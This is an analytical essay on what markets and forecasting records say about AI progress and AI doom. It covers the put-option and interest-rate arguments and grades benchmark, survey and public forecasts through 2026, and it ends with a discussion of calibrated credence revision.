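Tyler Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) that market prices offer "basically zero support" for predictions of doom. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), on the same blog, he asked why people who really expect AI to cause a catastrophe aren't betting on a fall in share prices.

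The simplest such bet is to short the market, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Cowen quotes a reply from the writer Tom Chivers, whose median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, so shorting would lose money. Chivers also sees some risk that AI kills everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless.

Cowen answers that Chivers can keep his shares and also buy put options. A put option is the right to sell shares at a fixed price. If that price is far below the market price, the option is cheap and pays off only in a crash. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on these options as insurance. He thinks most bad scenarios include a period of great alarm, well before everyone dies, when people could take their profits.

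This deals with Chivers's first point and much of the timing risk. The buyer of a put can lose only its price, whereas a short seller's losses have no limit. A short seller may also run out of cash and have to close the bet early if shares double before they crash. Whether puts are a good buy depends on how often doom comes with a warning and how much option sellers charge.

Suppose a $1 put pays $20 if the market crashes within a year, so that it breaks even at a 5% chance of a crash. Suppose also that the chance of a crash for ordinary reasons is 4%, because sellers charge extra for taking the risk. A person who sees a 2% yearly chance of doom should add only the cases in which a crash comes first and leaves time to collect:

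| Share of dooms with a crash first | Total chance of a crash payout | Expected payout per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | $0.80 |
| A quarter | 4.5% | $0.90 |
| Half | 5% | $1.00 |
| All | 6% | $1.20 |

Even in the last row, someone spending $5,000 a year would expect to gain only $1,000, and might have only months to enjoy it. So someone can take a 2% yearly risk of doom very seriously and still reasonably decide not to buy puts. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone who puts the risk at 20% a year and expects plenty of warning.

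Cowen suspects that people don't buy the puts because, deep down, they know that AI "really won't be that bad after all". But most people never buy put options, even against risks they plainly believe in, so not buying these is weak evidence of what they think about AI.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied in September that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as "buy Nvidia", and that it had paid off well. Cowen had anticipated this reply and regards such purchases as easy bets, because someone who is completely wrong about AI can still earn a normal return on shares. He is right that owning Nvidia is no evidence of a belief in doom, but it is some evidence that these people took AI seriously before most investors did.

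Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, questioned whether expecting doom implies that shares are too expensive. He calculated that someone with his views could still value the S&P 500 at its current price of about 20 times expected yearly earnings. In a simplified version of his calculation, the fair price of a company that pays out all its earnings is one year's earnings divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate. With a required return of 8% and growth of 3%, that is 1/0.05, or 20 times earnings. If AI raises growth to 5% but brings a 2% yearly chance of doom, the price is 1/(0.08 − 0.05 + 0.02), which is again 20 times earnings.

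Shapira's argument also weakens Cowen's claim that market prices count against doom. If hopes of growth and fears of extinction cancel out, a worried investor would expect share prices to look ordinary. Chow and colleagues had made a similar point, and preferred interest rates because both effects move them in the same direction.

Shapira reasonably concedes that on interest rates Cowen "has me". A person who sees a 2% yearly chance of doom should think that long-term bonds pay about 2 points too little, and the natural response is to borrow. Borrowing also avoids the timing problem, since the borrower has the money before anything happens. But households pay higher interest rates than the US government. If a bank charges them 4 points more, a 2% yearly risk of doom doesn't make the loan worthwhile.

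### AI share prices and spending

The value of AI companies is the most visible sign of investors' enthusiasm for AI, but it is probably the worst guide to the chance of AGI, because AI can be very profitable without being general.

A hypothetical chip company's shares are worth $100 if AI disappoints, $300 if AI becomes a large ordinary business, and $500 if AGI arrives. If the shares trade at $250, that price is consistent with an investor who sees no chance of AGI, a 75% chance of a large ordinary business and a 25% chance of disappointment. It is equally consistent with an investor who puts those chances at 30%, 15% and 55%.

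AGI might not raise share prices overall. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today. Many companies could also lose their business to AI. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* links a sell-off in shares to an essay by Citrini Research, which imagined AI working so well that it destroyed the business models of established firms.

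Spending is somewhat better evidence, because a company that builds too many data centres can go bankrupt. Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter (2026), who argue that the big technology companies' spending on AI, combined with the industry's own forecasts, implies expectations of high but very uncertain economic growth. Expecting high growth is not the same as expecting AGI, however. A company that expects to sell a lot of coding assistants would build many of the same data centres as one that expects AGI, at least until the data centres cost more than ordinary AI services could ever earn back.

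## Forecasts that have already come due

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the deadline passes. But many AGI forecasters have also predicted exam results, medals and company revenue, and some of those outcomes are now known.

### The 2022 tournament

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts. On four questions about AI, participants had given low probabilities to what happened:

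| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' Olympiad forecast works out to odds of about 42 to 1 against, and the experts' to nearly 11 to 1 against, which is close to Paul Christiano's 8%. If the four results were independent, the probability of all four happening would be about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the experts deserve much less extra credit than that.

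The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered green technology, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off. Experts seem to have expected quick progress in their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

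Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the recent trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend.

Superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. Sarma and colleagues describe how the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. On the MATH benchmark, AI scored near the top of the range that forecasters had thought possible. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. The Metaculus forecast and Steinhardt's own were the most reliable.

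### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that he was more optimistic than most. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, his forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

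The later FrontierMath score may not be fully comparable with the forecasts, because the research organisation Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Even if no AI could have been marked correct on any of the faulty problems, 94% on the corrected test would equal about 55% on the old one, still far above Todd's 32%.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he often put his forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older one. He also thought of scores as rising by a steady number of percentage points, but at the low end of a test, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

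LEAP's time-horizon forecasts went out of date even faster. In April 2026, AI had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the tasks AI could complete at that rate would be by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

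The experts' answer implies that the time horizon would double about every 216 days. That is close to its historical doubling time of 210 days, according to Redwood Research, but in 2025 it had been doubling every 135 days. The experts seem to have expected progress to slow to its earlier pace. At the 2025 rate, the time horizon would reach about 5.6 hours by the end of 2026, close to Todd's forecast of 6.

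METR's own staff have also been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours at 50% success by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In March, Cotra guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the figure would pass 100 hours by December, if it was still measurable.

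Measurement had already become difficult. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could solve 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

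### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

The 2016 survey asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded their median predictions soon after ChatGPT came out and found that six milestones had come early and six late. The researchers had correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023. They had also expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans and beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* by about 2021, but it still could do neither.

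The 2022 survey did much worse. Nine of its 32 milestones came early, eight of them so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. About three such surprises would be normal for 32 milestones. Some of the nine had happened before the survey began, including AI beating top poker players in 2019, which respondents expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached another five about three months after the survey ended, though the median forecasts had put them four to ten years away.

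Alexander adds that no milestone in the 2022 survey came late. This counts for little, because none could have been late when he was writing, which was before the earliest median date of 2024.

The largest miss comes from the December 2024 survey. According to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI's system solved one of those, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and the Riemann proof settled another in November.

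Assuming a constant chance per year, a median date 29 years away implies about a 4% chance within the 21 months it took, or 24 to 1 against. Forecasters who answered later came closer but were still surprised. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help solve one. They gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Aigazine. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027, or 13 to 1 against. He had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas.

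### A group that was nearly right about 2025

Some forecasters did well on AI benchmarks. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, to forecast AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
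| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

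OpenAI's o3 model came out while the survey was running, so each range gives the score before its release first and the score after it second.

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, and one was too high. On FrontierMath, Todd gave a lower number even though he answered months later and his forecast had an extra year to run, and his number was still higher than most of the LEAP panel's. Half of the AI Digest group expected HLMI by 2030, so people who already believed in fast progress predicted this benchmark better than LEAP's more varied panel.

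The group was less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. OpenAI raised its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which the group had given only a 30% chance. The group's revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure, but many expected the companies' revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold even from the true figure of about $6.4 billion.

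### Predictions that were too early

Public predictions by well-known people have a worse record. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks 11 of the boldest. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked only one correct, the prediction about the Olympiad gold medal. It marked the other four wrong. Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei said AI would soon write 90% of code. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim about radiologists.

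Some of these predictions were late rather than completely wrong. AI now writes over 90% of the code at Amodei's own company, but this took far longer than the three to six months he predicted. His January 2025 forecast that AI would beat almost all humans at almost everything still has a year left, since Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as saying "2026 or 2027".

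The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast at first. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that its curve put AI's time horizon at 80% success at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes that August, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 in November, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. AI then passed three hours by May 2026, so the curve was too high by a factor of nine at the end of 2025, but AI was well under a year behind it.

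Todd compares his own forecasts of AI progress with those of other groups. He judges that superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, AI experts did better but still underestimated its pace, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that what executives predict within six months takes six to 18 months. He estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. In that scenario, the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

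AI's effects on the wider economy have been smaller than the boldest predictions implied. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in economic growth or employment by now. But the use of AI at work grew faster than expected. The usual forecast was that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%.

### How the choice of predictions changes the verdict

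The Ledger's record suggests that people exaggerate AI progress, and Todd's suggests that they underestimate it. Both can be right, because they grade different predictions. The Ledger looks for the most prominent claims, and a claim that something dramatic will happen soon attracts more attention than a claim that it will take 30 years. Todd relies heavily on panels and surveys, in which people answer questions that somebody else chose.

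The Ledger also marks predictions as hits or misses without accounting for the forecaster's confidence. It credits its only hit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave Olympiad gold just a 16% chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten predictions at 20% each should see about two come true, the same 20% success rate as the Ledger's five.

Graders can change the verdict on a forecast by choosing what to measure. Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. The Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against his advice, but it does not show whether deep learning reads scans better than radiologists do.

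Grading forecasts before their deadline makes it look as if forecasters underestimated AI progress more often than they did. Todd was writing in October 2026 about several forecasts for the end of that year. A forecast that AI had already passed was too low, but one that AI had not reached could not yet be counted as too high. His own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue may still prove too high. This bias makes the list of underestimates longer than the list of overestimates, but it cannot explain a forecast of 32% on a test where AI scored 94%.

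Picking out the worst miss also exaggerates the error. If a survey asks about 32 independent milestones and each has a 4% chance of arriving very early, there is a 73% chance that at least one will. The 2054 forecast would therefore be weak evidence on its own, but it is more persuasive because LEAP's experts and Todd also underestimated progress in mathematics.

### From milestones to AGI

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than the experts did to the results AI went on to achieve. They also gave AGI by 2030 a 1% probability, compared with the AI experts' 9%. If superforecasters underestimate AI in general, their AGI dates are probably too late as well.

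The argument supports moving those dates earlier, but not by any particular amount. The December 2024 survey's error on mathematics was about 28 years, and subtracting that from its 2042 date for HLMI would give 2014, a decade before the survey. The two dates were already hard to reconcile. Respondents expected machines that outperform people at every task 12 years before they expected AI to solve a famous open problem, even though such machines would be better than any mathematician, so they evidently did not work out one date from the other.

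AGI may also depend on abilities that the milestones do not test. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs both excellent mathematics, expected in 2045, and the ability to learn on the job for months, expected in 2050. If AI masters mathematics in 2026, the forecaster was wrong by 19 years about the first requirement but can still reasonably expect the second in 2050. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI because they interpret the scores differently.

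Two studies have checked whether accurate forecasters lean towards one long-term view. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between accuracy on the 38 settled questions and beliefs about risks to humanity by 2100. This is a weak test of the argument about AGI, because most of those questions were not about AI and extinction risk is a different subject from AGI dates. Epoch AI made a more relevant comparison using the AI Digest survey, and found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. However, nearly everyone in that survey expected HLMI by 2040, so the comparison does not cover people with much longer timelines.

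Forecasters may have already corrected for their past mistakes, which is worth checking before adjusting their new forecasts. In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Moving their AGI date earlier because of what superforecasters got wrong in 2022 could correct the same error twice.

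### Benchmarks and real work

*The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026) makes the strongest recent case against relying on these milestones. In Naam's data on how staff use AI, the real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success lasted about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upward for impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

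Part of the gap arises because METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while a specialist who knows the project might work up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would still leave a three- to fourfold gap.

A fixed gap would not delay AGI by much. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 20 months if the time horizon doubles every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. If so, adding a fixed number of months to a benchmark forecast would not correct it. But his evidence for this covers only June to October, and the tasks that staff give to AI may change as they come to trust it.

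Other writers had raised the same problem with less data. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. Timothy Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks often involve other people and shifting goals, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well. Hanania uses Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to answer a critic who had inferred very short timelines from benchmark trends.

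METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This would be surprising if AI were helping only with trivial tasks. The speed-up was also larger than some well-informed people expected. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

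But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR also found that AI mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers and seldom worked alone. Both sets of findings could be correct, because a company can speed up a great deal by handing thousands of short tasks to AI.

The proofs and the revenue are harder for Naam to explain away. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, so proving it was real work, though a computer can check a proof, unlike a business plan. Revenue does not depend on a benchmark, and it exceeded even the forecasts of people who expected AGI soon. Naam's data also matter less for a definition like Metaculus's, which an AI can mostly satisfy by passing tests, than for one that requires AI to do all office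 work.

### Can forecasters expect to change their minds?

The AI Impacts date for HLMI has moved earlier three times in a row. This trend suggests, but does not establish, that the date will move earlier again and that today's forecasts are therefore too late.

A forecaster whose credences follow the rules of probability cannot expect this of their own forecast. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2036 a 30% chance and is waiting for a report on whether AI is speeding up research. They see a 25% chance of a large speed-up, which would raise their credence to 60%, and a 75% chance of little or none, which would lower it to 20%. The average of their possible future credences is:

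0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

This average equals their current credence of 30%. Their credence will probably fall, but the less likely rise would be three times as large, so the two balance. If the average were 40%, their credence should already be 40%. Otherwise someone could buy an AGI contract from them for 30 cents now and expect, on average, to sell it back for 40 cents.

The rule applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed date, not to median dates. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, the median stays the same number of years away, so it moves one year later with every year that passes without AGI. A forecaster who assumes a constant chance should expect to push the date back in most years, but the surveys' median dates have moved earlier.

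Even so, a credence can rise a long way without any mistake. Someone who starts at 10% has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 50%. If they reached it more often than that, and half of the events then happened, more than 10% of the events would happen. In general, the chance of reaching a higher credence is at most the starting credence divided by the higher one:

| Forecast | Earlier credence | Later credence | Highest chance of such a rise |
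|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: transformative AI by 2036 | 15% in 2020 | 35% in 2022 | 43% |
| AI Impacts: HLMI by 2042 | about 33% in 2016 | 50% in 2024 | about 66% |
| AI Impacts: famous mathematical problem by September 2026 | about 4% in 2024 | 100% | about 4% |

The AI Impacts figures are estimates based on a constant yearly chance and on treating each survey as the view of a single forecaster. On that basis, the 19-year shift in the HLMI date looks much less dramatic. It corresponds to a rise in the chance of HLMI by 2042 from about a third to a half, and a good forecaster could easily have made that change after seeing ChatGPT arrive. Three moves in the same direction are not remarkable either, since all three would match a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way.

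The narrower forecasts provide better evidence of error. Alexander found that the typical milestone date moved three years later in the six years from 2016 to 2022. He suspects that many respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable, such as five years for a moderately hard task, and give about the same wait whenever they are asked. People who answer this way will keep being surprised once progress speeds up. Superforecasters underestimated AI benchmark results in Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and LEAP, though by LEAP they had enough evidence to correct for the error.

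The people who publish detailed AGI timelines have not erred so consistently. In early 2025, Greenblatt saw a reasonable case that AI would complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August. GPT-5 managed tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes at that success rate, and he and several others moved their dates later. They moved them earlier again in 2026, after the release of stronger models and METR's report. One would expect forecasters who respond to evidence to revise in both directions.
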